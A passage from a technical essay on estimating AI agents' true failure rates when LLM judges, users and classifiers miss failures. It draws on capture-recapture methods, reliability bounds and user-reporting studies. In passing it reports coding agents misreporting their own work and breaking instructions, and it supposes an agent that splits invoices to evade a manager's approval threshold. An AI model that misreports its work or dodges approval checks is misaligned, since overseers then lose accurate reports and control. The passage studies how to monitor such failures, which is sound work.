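and similar expressions give the other three shares. The four shares add up to 1, so the fourth follows from the other three. That leaves three figures from which to estimate five unknowns, which is too few. Extra detectors or groups of sessions supply more:

| Design | Figures available | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, one group of sessions | 3 | 5 |
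| Two detectors, two groups with different failure rates | 6 | 6 |
| Three detectors, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Four detectors, one group | 15 | 9 |

Hui and Walter published the two-group design in 1980 for medical tests. An agent's operator might use bookings and refunds as the two groups. The groups must have different failure rates, but each detector must be equally accurate in both. Fiedler's judges were not equally accurate on two models, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the sessions it reads. A judge may therefore be better at spotting a wrong refund than a wrong booking.

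With three or more detectors, the usual method goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979):

1. Guess which sessions failed, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the failure rate and each detector's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each session failed, so that accurate detectors count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

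Suppose the operator of the invented agent runs three judges, each with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, and their errors are independent. A session that exactly two judges mark has a 94% chance of being a failure, and one that none of them marks has a 0.3% chance. All three judges would miss 6.4% of the failures (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 256 of the 4,000, while a single judge would miss 1,600.

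Multiplying the chances in this way requires conditional independence. Among failed sessions, one judge's verdict must give no information about another's, and the same must hold among sound sessions. Suppose instead that the three judges are copies of one model and always agree, so they all mark the same 4,320 sessions. The best-fitting solution is then that all three are perfect and the failure rate is 4.32%. Under that solution, the 1,600 missed failures count as certain successes and the 1,920 false alarms as certain failures.

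### Judges that share their mistakes

Different language models make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two judges on a panel of nine. By the formula used earlier for sessions that fail together, nine such votes are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A latent-class model fitted without labels would have counted those 51 wrong verdicts among its most certain.

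Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared repeated ratings with human labels and found that conditional independence failed for every model and prompt tested. On the balanced part of the data, ten ratings held as much information as one or two independent ones. A standard latent-class model underestimated error rates and gave intervals that were too narrow. Adding one parameter for the correlation brought the intervals close to their intended coverage.

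Different types of judge can also make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 items on which a cheaper kind of automatic judge had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation in the paper is that the written criterion clearly supported one answer and the human label gave another. Some of these shared "errors" may therefore come from odd labels, which is a reason to check labels as well as judges.

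Operators can partly test for dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests looking for correlations between judges that remain after allowing for uncertainty about the true labels. If any remain, the operator can first try a model with a shared influence, such as a confusing prompt that misleads every judge, and then a model with a separate link between each pair of judges.

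However, three detectors supply seven figures for seven unknowns, which leaves none for a test. Four detectors leave six spare figures, but allowing a correlation for each of the six pairs, separately in failed and sound sessions, would add 12 unknowns. The operator has to assume that most of these correlations are absent or add some human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* recommends labelling a small sample before relying on a fit without labels. It also finds that extra human labels are more useful than extra ratings when the ratings separate the two classes poorly and the aim is to estimate an overall rate.

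### Planting failures on purpose

An operator can also create failures whose number is known. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972. Someone inserts artificial defects into a program, a tester searches it, and the share of planted defects that the tester finds serves as an estimate of the share of real ones found:

real failures = real failures caught × failures planted ÷ planted failures caught

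Suppose the operator of the invented agent adds 200 failed sessions to the judge's queue and the judge marks 120 of them. The estimated number of failures is 2,400 × 200 ÷ 120, or 4,000. The interval for the judge's sensitivity on planted failures is 53% to 67%, much narrower than the 39% to 78% from the 20 failures in a random review of 500 sessions. The method suits judges and human reviewers, but it is less suitable for measuring how often users complain, because the operator would have to give real customers wrong bookings.

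Planted failures can also reveal a detector that does not work at all. The personal-assistant system that Wu studied had automatic checks for 90 rules about how it should run. For months, 67 of the checks did nothing because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field of a settings file. It ran an empty command each time and recorded a pass, since an empty command produces no error.

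Someone found the fault by adding a new rule and deliberately breaking it to confirm that the check would fail, but the check passed. Comparing detectors would not have helped here, because a detector that never marks anything has no overlap with any other. Wu's team now deliberately breaks every new rule before relying on its check. In a wider exercise, they injected 16 kinds of damage, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks eventually caught all 16, but only after the team had added more checks in response to the first attempt, so the final score doesn't estimate how well they would catch other kinds of damage.

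### Whether planted failures resemble real ones

Wu later built an automatic reader to look for errors that the same system had turned into plausible text. Its first layer has five fixed rules, each based on a past incident (Wu, 2026, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*). One rule flags error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word.

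In an offline test, the fixed rules alone flagged all six known failures and none of four sound texts. When Wu switched off the rule that caught a known failure, the remaining rules missed it. But even the full set of rules caught none of four failures of new kinds, such as an invented conference acceptance. The detector's measured sensitivity was therefore 100% or 0%, depending on whether its designer had seen the failures beforehand. These are tiny samples from one system, and the people who built the detector also chose the examples.

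The reader raised no alarms in a 26-day trial or in the 12 days of full operation that Wu analysed, so Wu reports its live precision as undefined. A check in October 2026 found 56 later entries, also without an alarm. During that later period, however, the human operator noticed that a nightly report contained a made-up reliability rating and too high a rating for a social-media source. The five existing rules could not detect either error, and Wu added a sixth the same day.

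Wu also sorted 24 past incidents by whether a reader of the system's output could have caught them. Three were fully detectable this way and five were partly detectable. The other 16 left nothing in the output to read, for instance because a scheduled job had never run. Planting more bad text would not measure how often the operator misses failures like these.

A planted failure can hide a broken check. Wu describes an alert that was meant to detect when the language model was completely unavailable by searching a log for a certain phrase. The alert passed its test because the test inserted the phrase, but the monitored program had never written it. The new reader had a similar problem on its first day of full operation, when its results were added too late to affect the system's quality scores. To catch such faults, the operator has to cause a real failure, for example by cutting off access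 to the model, and check whether it appears in the final count.

In software testing, Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the invented judge caught 160 of the 200 planted failures but only 60% of the real ones, the estimate would be 3,000 real failures when there were 4,000. The NASA experiments reduced this risk by reinserting defects that people had made while writing the documents or that later development had exposed. An operator can also replay old agent failures, though these are all failures that somebody noticed. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) argue that estimators tested on known defects should also be tested on natural ones before being used in real development.

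The operator can compare the judge's catch rate on planted failures with its catch rate on natural failures found by reviewing random sessions. However, the 20 or so natural failures in 500 random sessions are too few for a precise comparison.

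## The case that the record supports only a bound

Every estimate of the true failure rate depends on how many failures the detectors miss. An operator can measure that only on failures that somebody has found or planted, and sceptics doubt that the result holds for the rest. They think the operator should claim only a bound on the failure rate, with a stated level of confidence.

In the invented record, users and the judge together found 2,480 different failures, so at least 2.48% of the sessions failed. An upper limit depends on what happened in the other 97,520 sessions. If the operator is sure that the two detectors together catch at least 40% of failures, there were at most about 6,200. Without a minimum catch rate, the record rules out only failure rates below 2.48%.

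### What engineers conclude from a clean record

Most work on upper limits concerns records that contain no failures. An annex to IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, lists how long such a record must be for existing software to qualify for each of four safety levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) explains that the second-lowest level needs 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%. The 3,000 comes from the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of failure-free demands. For 3,000 demands that limit is 0.1%, the strict end of the range for that level.

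Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can collect a long enough record for life-critical software. Their example is a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. Agents rarely have to meet such a strict target, and a popular agent handles thousands of sessions a day.

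The harder condition for agents is that somebody has to notice the failures. Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether a result is right. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the same standard, states that for a clean operating history to count, "the oracle for detecting failure must have been perfect". Daniels and Tudor distrust most statistical claims about software and say that any such claim requires, among other things, an effective system for observing and recording faults. But they set aside the difficulty of telling whether an output is correct.

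In life testing, engineers run a program on a large number of cases and use the number of failures, even if it is zero, to put an upper limit on the failure probability. Most analyses assume that the engineers see every failure. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) concluded in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that the usual calculation overstates the confidence in the limit when engineers miss failures. The journal version appeared in 1994 as *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing*. Shin and Lee (1984) had already observed in *Error Detection Process* that reliability analyses either assumed immediate detection or ignored the damage done by imperfect detection.

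Ammann and colleagues also concluded that imperfect detection does not necessarily prevent life testing from establishing the very low failure probabilities that critical systems require. However, engineers can't necessarily be as confident as they want that the probability is that low unless they make very strong assumptions about the detector, which Ammann and colleagues thought unlikely to hold in practice. They expected life testing to be useful only where very high confidence is not required.

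### The bound when some failures go unseen

Simple arithmetic shows how a low bound can survive imperfect detection. Suppose the detector sees each failure with probability d, independently of the others. As with reviewers who overlook some failures, the rule of three then limits only the rate of failures that the detector sees. After n sessions without a recorded failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is approximately

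3 ÷ (n × d)

In effect, n sessions with this detector are worth n × d sessions with a perfect one. For 3,000 sessions without a recorded failure, the results are:

| Share of failures the detector sees | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Real confidence that the rate is below 0.1% | Clean sessions needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 60% | 0.17% | 83% | 5,000 |
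| 30% | 0.33% | 59% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 14% | 60,000 |

If users report only 5% of failures, an operator who relies on complaints might claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% when the record supports only 14% confidence. A record of 60,000 sessions without a complaint would support the claim, and the invented agent handles that many in less than a quarter. Complaints can even be an economical way to bound the rate of rare disasters. If users report 30% of disasters, 100,000 sessions without a report, which is one quarter's volume, give an upper bound of one in 10,000. Experts who miss nothing would have to review 30,000 sessions and find no disasters to establish the same bound.

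*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) recommended this correction to suppliers of the European Space Agency. It calls d the oracle's "coverage" and multiplies the failure probability by it in the usual formulas. Coverage is below 1 if the oracle has design faults, doesn't observe everything the program does, or checks for a property that a correct result must have but a wrong one can also have. For example, a check that a list is in order will pass a sorted list that is missing an item, and a check that an agent has made a booking will pass a booking for the wrong date.

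Strigini and Littlewood add that coverage may vary with the failure rate. This could easily happen with an agent whose developers fix the conspicuous failures first. Suppose a judge detects 60% of failures when 4% of sessions fail, and that share falls in proportion to the failure rate. Then 3,000 sessions with no detected failures give an upper bound of about 0.8% on the failure rate, compared with 0.17% if the judge always detected 60%. With coverage falling this way, four times as many sessions would only halve the bound.

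### Why confidence can stop rising

If the operator knows that d is above some minimum, confidence in any given bound keeps rising towards 100% as clean sessions accumulate. It stops rising if the detector might be incapable of detecting the failure. A two-case example shows why. It is invented, not taken from Ammann and colleagues, and is much simpler than a real assessment.

Suppose an agent either never fails or fails in 1% of its sessions, and the operator starts by thinking both equally likely. There is a 95% chance that the detector sees every failure and a 5% chance that it is blind to them all. After n sessions without a recorded failure, Bayes' rule gives

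confidence that the agent never fails = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99ⁿ)

| Clean sessions in the invented example | Confidence if the detector certainly works | Confidence with a 5% chance that it is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| 300 | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 95.2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 95.2% |

The last term in the brackets approaches zero, but the 0.05 remains, because a blind detector produces a clean record however often the agent fails. Confidence therefore can't rise above 1 ÷ 1.05, or 95.2%. The clean record also raises the chance that the detector is blind, from 5% to 9.5%.

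If the faulty agent failed once in a million sessions instead of once in a hundred, the operator would need millions of clean sessions to get close to the ceiling, but the ceiling would be the same. A long record can thus support a very low bound, but with limited confidence. The ceiling does depend on the starting odds. If the operator initially gave the agent only a 10% chance of never failing, confidence would stop at 69%.

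A fuller model by Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, has the same kind of ceiling. They considered the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and allowed for a range of possible failure rates. In their model a correct oracle detects every failure, while an incorrect one passes everything, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. As clean tests accumulate, they shrink the part of the doubt that involves a correct oracle towards zero, but they don't reduce the part that involves an incorrect one.

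Littlewood and Wright then added a second kind of evidence, a formal verification that the program matches its specification. In one reasonably plausible example, this cut the remaining doubt to a third. But the two kinds of evidence aren't fully independent, because an error in the specification may also make the oracle wrong. For some starting beliefs, a successful verification lowered overall confidence. This can happen partly because the model lets any program pass verification against a wrong specification, so a pass makes a wrong specification somewhat more likely. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce the effect.

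The same dependence can arise between an agent and its judge. Suppose the operator gives both of them a policy document with the wrong refund deadline. The agent refuses valid refund requests and the judge approves every refusal, so thousands of sessions can be recorded as clean without exposing the mistake. An employee who checks refusals against the customers' contracts could find it on the first day.

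### Using a cautious value for detection

Defenders of clean records can reply that an operator can measure d and then assume a value at the low end of the measured range. Suppose the operator of the invented agent wants to limit how often it pays the wrong account. Experts have found 20 such payments in older records, and the judge had marked 12 of them. That puts d at about 60%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 78%. The agent then handles 3,000 payments, and staff who check the ones the judge marked find none that went to a wrong account. With d at 39%, the upper bound on the rate of such payments is 0.26%.

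This calculation can go wrong in two ways. There is about a 2.5% chance that the measurement overstated d so much that even 39% is too high, and a 5% chance of a clean record from an agent whose failure rate is at the bound. The operator can therefore claim at least 92.5% confidence. Replacing the 3 in the formula with 3.7 raises the confidence to 95% and the bound to 0.32%. That bound is still useful to an operator who only needs to know that the rate is below 1%.

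A cautious bound is much less useful when the operator has measured d badly. The small review of 1,000 sessions put the reporting probability for the invented agent's users between 0.6% and 17%. At 0.6%, 3,000 sessions without a complaint give an upper bound of 17%, and the operator would need 50,000 to lower it to 1%. The measurement can also go out of date, so the operator should retest a judge that suddenly marks nothing before relying on its clean record.

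### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The 20 wrong payments show that the judge can often recognise a payment to the wrong account, but they are no evidence that it would recognise a new kind of failure. For example, after an update the agent might start splitting large invoices into smaller payments, each just below the amount that needs a manager's approval. Every payment would reach the right account, and the judge might pass them all. The sceptics' argument is strongest here, because the ceiling depends on the chance that the detector cannot detect a failure, and nobody can measure that chance on failures that haven't happened. In a small test, Wu's rule-based reader caught every known failure but none of the new kinds.

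An operator can get some evidence by checking whether the detector caught each past kind of failure when it first appeared, before anyone wrote a rule for it. Suppose it caught all 20 kinds on record. If the next kind is like a random draw from the same source, the 95% upper bound on the chance of missing it is 14%. Using 14% as the chance of blindness in the two-case example would put the ceiling at 88%. To raise the ceiling to 99%, the detector would need to have caught about 300 kinds of failure without a miss, and few operators will have seen that many. The calculation also overstates the detector's reliability, because any kind that everybody missed is absent from the 20.

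Some detectors depend less on foreseeing how a failure will happen. Strigini and Littlewood describe testing autopilot software in a simulator by checking whether the craft stays on its route, whatever the software does internally. They also suggest checking for forbidden actions, which are often easier to specify than correct behaviour. The operator of a payments agent could compare the bank statement with the approved invoices every night. This would expose duplicate, missing and misdirected payments, even when nobody had foreseen the cause. But the split invoices would still pass because the totals match, unless the operator had also made splitting an invoice a forbidden action. Strigini and Littlewood warn that checks on outcomes miss some failures that matter, so the measured failure rate is only a lower bound.

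Even a perfect detector can't record a failure before the conditions for it arise. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. A bookkeeping agent may have a clean record from April to November and still fail at its first year-end. To apply a bound to the coming year, the operator has to know that the record covers the situations that will occur that year, or test the missing ones separately.

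### When a few failures are more reassuring than none

A clean record also loses value if sessions are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied software whose chance of failing depends on whether it failed the time before. If such software has long good spells and long bad ones, a clean record may cover only one good spell. They calculated the least confidence an assessor's evidence justifies, and found that assessors who start with too little confidence eventually become less confident as clean results accumulate. In some scenarios, a record without failures justified less confidence than a record with a few.

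Doubt about a detector can have the same effect. Suppose an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, and there is again a 5% chance that the detector misses every failure and a 95% chance that it catches every one. After 3,000 clean sessions, the operator should be only 66% confident that the rate is 0.1%. Even at the lower rate, the agent should have failed about three times, so the empty record is a reason to suspect the detector. If the detector had recorded three failures, the operator would know that it worked and could be almost certain of the lower rate, because an agent with a 5% rate would have failed about 150 times.

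This reassurance is limited because three recorded failures show only that the detector can catch failures of those kinds. It may still be unable to detect others. Salako and Zhao also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a given claim.

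## How often users notice a failure and say so

The bound an operator can draw from a clean record depends on the share of failures that is detected. If the agent's users are the only detector, that share is the probability that a user reports a failure, which is 5% in the invented record. Research on chatbots and coding agents has measured parts of this probability, usually without separating the reasons users stay silent.

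### Seeing, recognising and saying so

A failure leads to a report only if the user sees the faulty result, recognises that something is wrong and tells somebody. The reporting probability is the product of three chances:

reporting probability = chance of seeing × chance of recognising what was seen × chance of saying so once recognised

Suppose users of the invented agent open the result in half of the failed sessions, recognise 40% of the failures they see and report a quarter of those they recognise. Out of 4,000 failures, they would see 2,000, recognise 800 and report 200. Even if a better report button led them to report every failure they recognised, the operator would hear about only 800.

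Failures are harder to notice with an agent than with a chatbot, because much of the agent's work happens outside the conversation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate graphical interfaces, using web pages with manipulative designs such as hidden terms. Supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which were displayed side by side.

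Whether users recognise a failure depends on what they already know. Students describing their experience of AI errors mostly mentioned made-up citations and facts. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggests that these are the errors students can detect, but not necessarily the most frequent ones. Students notice obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects, where they most need help.

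People who recognise a failure may stop using the tool without reporting it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams and deliberately introduced errors at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the tool less. In a deployment, this would appear as falling traffic, with no complaint attached to any session. Researchers have paid more attention to such reactions than to reporting. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes a table of experiments that introduced AI errors, which records whether each one studied scepticism, verification or reliance, but not whether participants would have told the operator.

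### Reactions in 100,000 chats

The estimate that 79% of failed chats show no overt sign of trouble comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Its users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Potts and Sudhof drew 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, leaving out immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled each one, and found a failure in 62,557:

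| Type of failed conversation | What the user did | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Corrected the model, complained or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | Gave no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some problems and not to others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system relying on overt signals would catch 12% of failures. Users also react in the mixed conversations, so such a system could flag up to 21%, but it would miss some of the problems in those conversations.

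"Invisible" covers users who missed the problem, users who saw it and said nothing, and users who had no opportunity to react. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint about the answer. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. This figure better measures how often people let a failure pass while they are still in the conversation, although it also includes failures in the last reply, which the user never answered.

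Operators learn of fewer failures than users point out. A user who writes "no, I meant next Thursday" has told the model, but the operator will find out only by searching the logs. If the model then fixes the mistake, the failure counts only as a corrected error.

Potts and Sudhof first had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label failures by reading the transcripts directly, and the two models agreed on the type of failure in 86% of cases. In a later procedure, three models tagged each conversation with signals such as "user expresses frustration", and the two labellers saw only a summary of those tags. Agreement rose to 94%, but reading the same summary would make the labellers agree more even if the tags were wrong.

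The most common label is also the most doubtful. Potts and Sudhof call it "the walkaway", meaning that the user stops writing without having got what they wanted and without saying so. When the two models worked from transcripts alone, they agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49% of the time. Somebody who copies a good answer and closes the window leaves much the same trace as somebody who gives up. A labeller can judge whether the last answer looks adequate, but it has no record of what happened after the user left. Intercom would usually count the user's silence as a resolution, whereas this dataset may count it as a failure.

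The conversations are old and involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. To test whether the pattern persists, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1) answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and under 10% for the new ones, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

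The fall in failures is more informative than the persistence of invisible ones. No user read the new answers, so nobody could object to them, and most failures would have been invisible however the models performed. Some of the fall may also come from the labeller, Opus 4.6, missing more failures in the new answers. Potts and Sudhof argue that it can reliably find failures in the old conversations because it is far more capable than the models that took part in them. It has no such advantage over the newer models, which include Opus 4.6 itself.

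These are also chats, where the user usually reads the whole answer. An agent's user may read only a closing message that claims success, which would make failures harder to see. But agents often produce things that people can test. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and tend to know enough to dispute the answer.

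### Skilled users object more

In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how these results vary with a user's skill with AI. They sampled 1,000 conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025 in a larger version of WildChat, then removed two large groups of unusual conversations, which left 20,969. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency on a four-level scale.

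Fluent users had more failures, and reacted to far more of them. For every 100 conversations, the published rates work out as follows:

| Per 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24 | 64 |
| Failures with no reaction | 21 | 14 |
| Failures with some reaction | 3 | 50 |

The most fluent users met 2.7 times as many failures as the least fluent, but counting only user reactions would put the ratio at about 14. The most fluent users also brought harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the least fluent, which probably explains much of their higher failure rate.

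After controlling for conversation length and task complexity, a regression still showed that fluency made failures more visible. Other things equal, users reacted to a smaller share of failures in more complex tasks, so their objections are a less reliable way to catch failures when an agent is given harder work.

The fluency result is partly circular, though. The model rated fluency from the same transcripts, and the behaviours it looked for included refining the AI's output over several messages, while passive acceptance counted against a user. Objecting to a bad answer therefore tends to raise a user's fluency rating. Avoiding this would require a separate measure of skill, for example from a test before the conversation or from the user's earlier sessions.

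### Coding sessions in which the developer objected

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite blind spot. It covers 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 public software projects. Most of the developers worked with an agent inside a code editor, and the rest ran one from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger pieces of work.

GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes of "misalignment", which the study defines as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. A second pass by the same model threw out episodes that the conversation didn't support, and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could have more than one label:

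| Kind of misalignment | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% |

A failure counted as an episode only if a developer objected to it. When an agent misreported its work, it typically said that a feature or an upload worked, and the developer replied that it still failed. When an agent misread a request, the developer usually saw a plausible but unintended result, such as endless scrolling instead of numbered pages. Malformed commands often produce an error message immediately. Of those with a visible resolution, agents corrected about a fifth without help.

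The study therefore can't measure what share of failures developers notice. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, and exclude output that developers silently reject and code that they repair by hand. Their coverage check, which scored 1.77 out of 2 on 30 sessions, tested whether the pipeline had found developers' objections, not failures. One of the two common reasons for rejecting an episode was that the model had criticised the agent although the developer expressed no dissatisfaction. Some of those episodes may have been real failures that the developer overlooked.

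This affects how to read several of the study's headline results. Among the 9% of episodes with a visible resolution, 91% were resolved only after the developer pushed back. That figure doesn't show that agents seldom correct themselves, because an agent that corrected itself before anyone objected would not have entered the data. In 90.5% of episodes, the only damage was extra effort and lost trust. Failures that nobody caught could have done more damage, since nobody stopped them.

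Tang and colleagues expect the record of failures to be more complete for violated instructions and overreach, which prompt users to complain, than for small coding errors that a developer fixes in the editor without mentioning them.

Developers who worked in an editor had 0.132 episodes per message they sent, compared with 0.051 on the command line. Agents may go wrong more often in editors, but developers also follow the work more closely there, so they may notice more failures. Objections also tended to recur. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Tang and colleagues treat this as misalignment that persists, and it may be, but a developer who habitually complains would produce the same pattern.

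When researchers reuse such recordings, failures that users didn't report can go unreported again. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions to test new agents. Each simulated user's standards come from the real user's messages and from outcomes that the real user "implicitly accepted". If the real user missed a bug, the simulated user may accept it too.

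### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Neither dataset shows whether people become more watchful as they get used to an agent, but usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides some evidence. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to full auto-approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 chose it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

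Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, they are as attentive as before but direct their attention better.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents the same data less favorably, under a heading that says experienced users grant more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". On that view, people have stopped checking most actions, and four extra interruptions per hundred turns make up for little of the lost checking.

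Anthropic lists other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. A selection effect is also possible, because people who got poor results could have stopped using the product long before their 750th session.

An interruption is weak evidence that a user has caught an error. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

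The interruption rate can't show which of the two readings is right without a count of the turns that needed interrupting. Suppose experienced users of the invented agent interrupt 90 of every 1,000 turns, a rate of 9%, and 60 of those 1,000 turns are going wrong. The users might stop 50 of the 60, or they might interrupt mainly out of impatience and stop only 10.

### What people catch when researchers plant the errors

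Planted errors supply that missing count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment that used them to test for "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had described this problem earlier. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

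The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%, 95% interval about 12% to 16%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. In ordinary use, Claude Code users also approve most permission requests (97%), though this might only mean that nearly all requests are safe. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so people evidently do push back when a request gives them something to think about.

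This is the best evidence that users are paying less attention, but it covers approval requests, not interruptions. If people who have seen 50 requests catch only one in 20 dangerous commands, an experienced user who switches to auto-approval gives up a check that was catching very little. It is still unclear whether the same user interrupts the agent at the right times.

The exact figure may be unreliable for several reasons. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect who reaches 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. And Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing human approval with auto mode, in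 which an automatic classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Because the number of planted commands is known, the experiment also tests capture–recapture. Testers and classifier both stopped 137 commands, so the two-detector formula estimates a total of 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978, compared with the actual 1,053. By that estimate, 35 commands escaped both detectors, but the true number was 110. The classifier blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of those they approved, so the two detectors tended to catch the same ones.

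People catch more mistakes when asked to look for them. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers deliberately made some of its ratings wrong, then had experts score how much they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

That false-alarm rate matters when failures are rare. If users of the invented agent judged every session as these experts judged ratings, they would flag 1,760 of the 4,000 failures and 9,600 of the 96,000 sound sessions. More than four in five complaints would be mistaken, and the operator would have to check every complaint. Real users presumably complain only when they are surer than that, so they raise fewer false alarms but also report fewer real failures.

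Other experiments try to find the step at which users miss a failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent's work, which was correct, silently flawed or visibly failing, and recorded where they looked and what they accepted. Eye tracking can distinguish a programmer who never looked at the faulty line from one who read it and thought it was fine. An earlier part of the study, with 12 people, found that users often let their checking lapse without realizing it, so operators can't rely much on users' own reports of whether they checked a result.

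*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 36 errors in a research paper written by an agent and had eight machine-learning researchers review it. Four of them used an AI assistant to check the evidence. The design suits long reports because one reader can come across many errors. But with four people in each group, one unusually careful reviewer could change the result.

### Measuring it in one deployment

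How often users notice and report a failure depends so much on the task, the user and the display that operators have to measure it on their own agent, starting from failures found without the users' help.

Suppose reviewers of the invented agent read 2,500 random sessions, check the outcomes in the booking system and find 100 failures. At 20 minutes a session, this would take about 830 hours. The operator waits until most complaints would normally have arrived, then checks whether each user affected by a failure opened the result and reported a problem. Before telling these users about the failures, the operator asks them whether the result did what they needed and what they did with it. The operator also asks a similar number of users whose sessions had no failures, to measure how often people claim to have noticed a problem that wasn't there.

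With the chances assumed at the start of this section, the results would be:

| What the user did | Failures out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the result | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| Recognised the failure before the operator asked | 20 | 13% to 29% |
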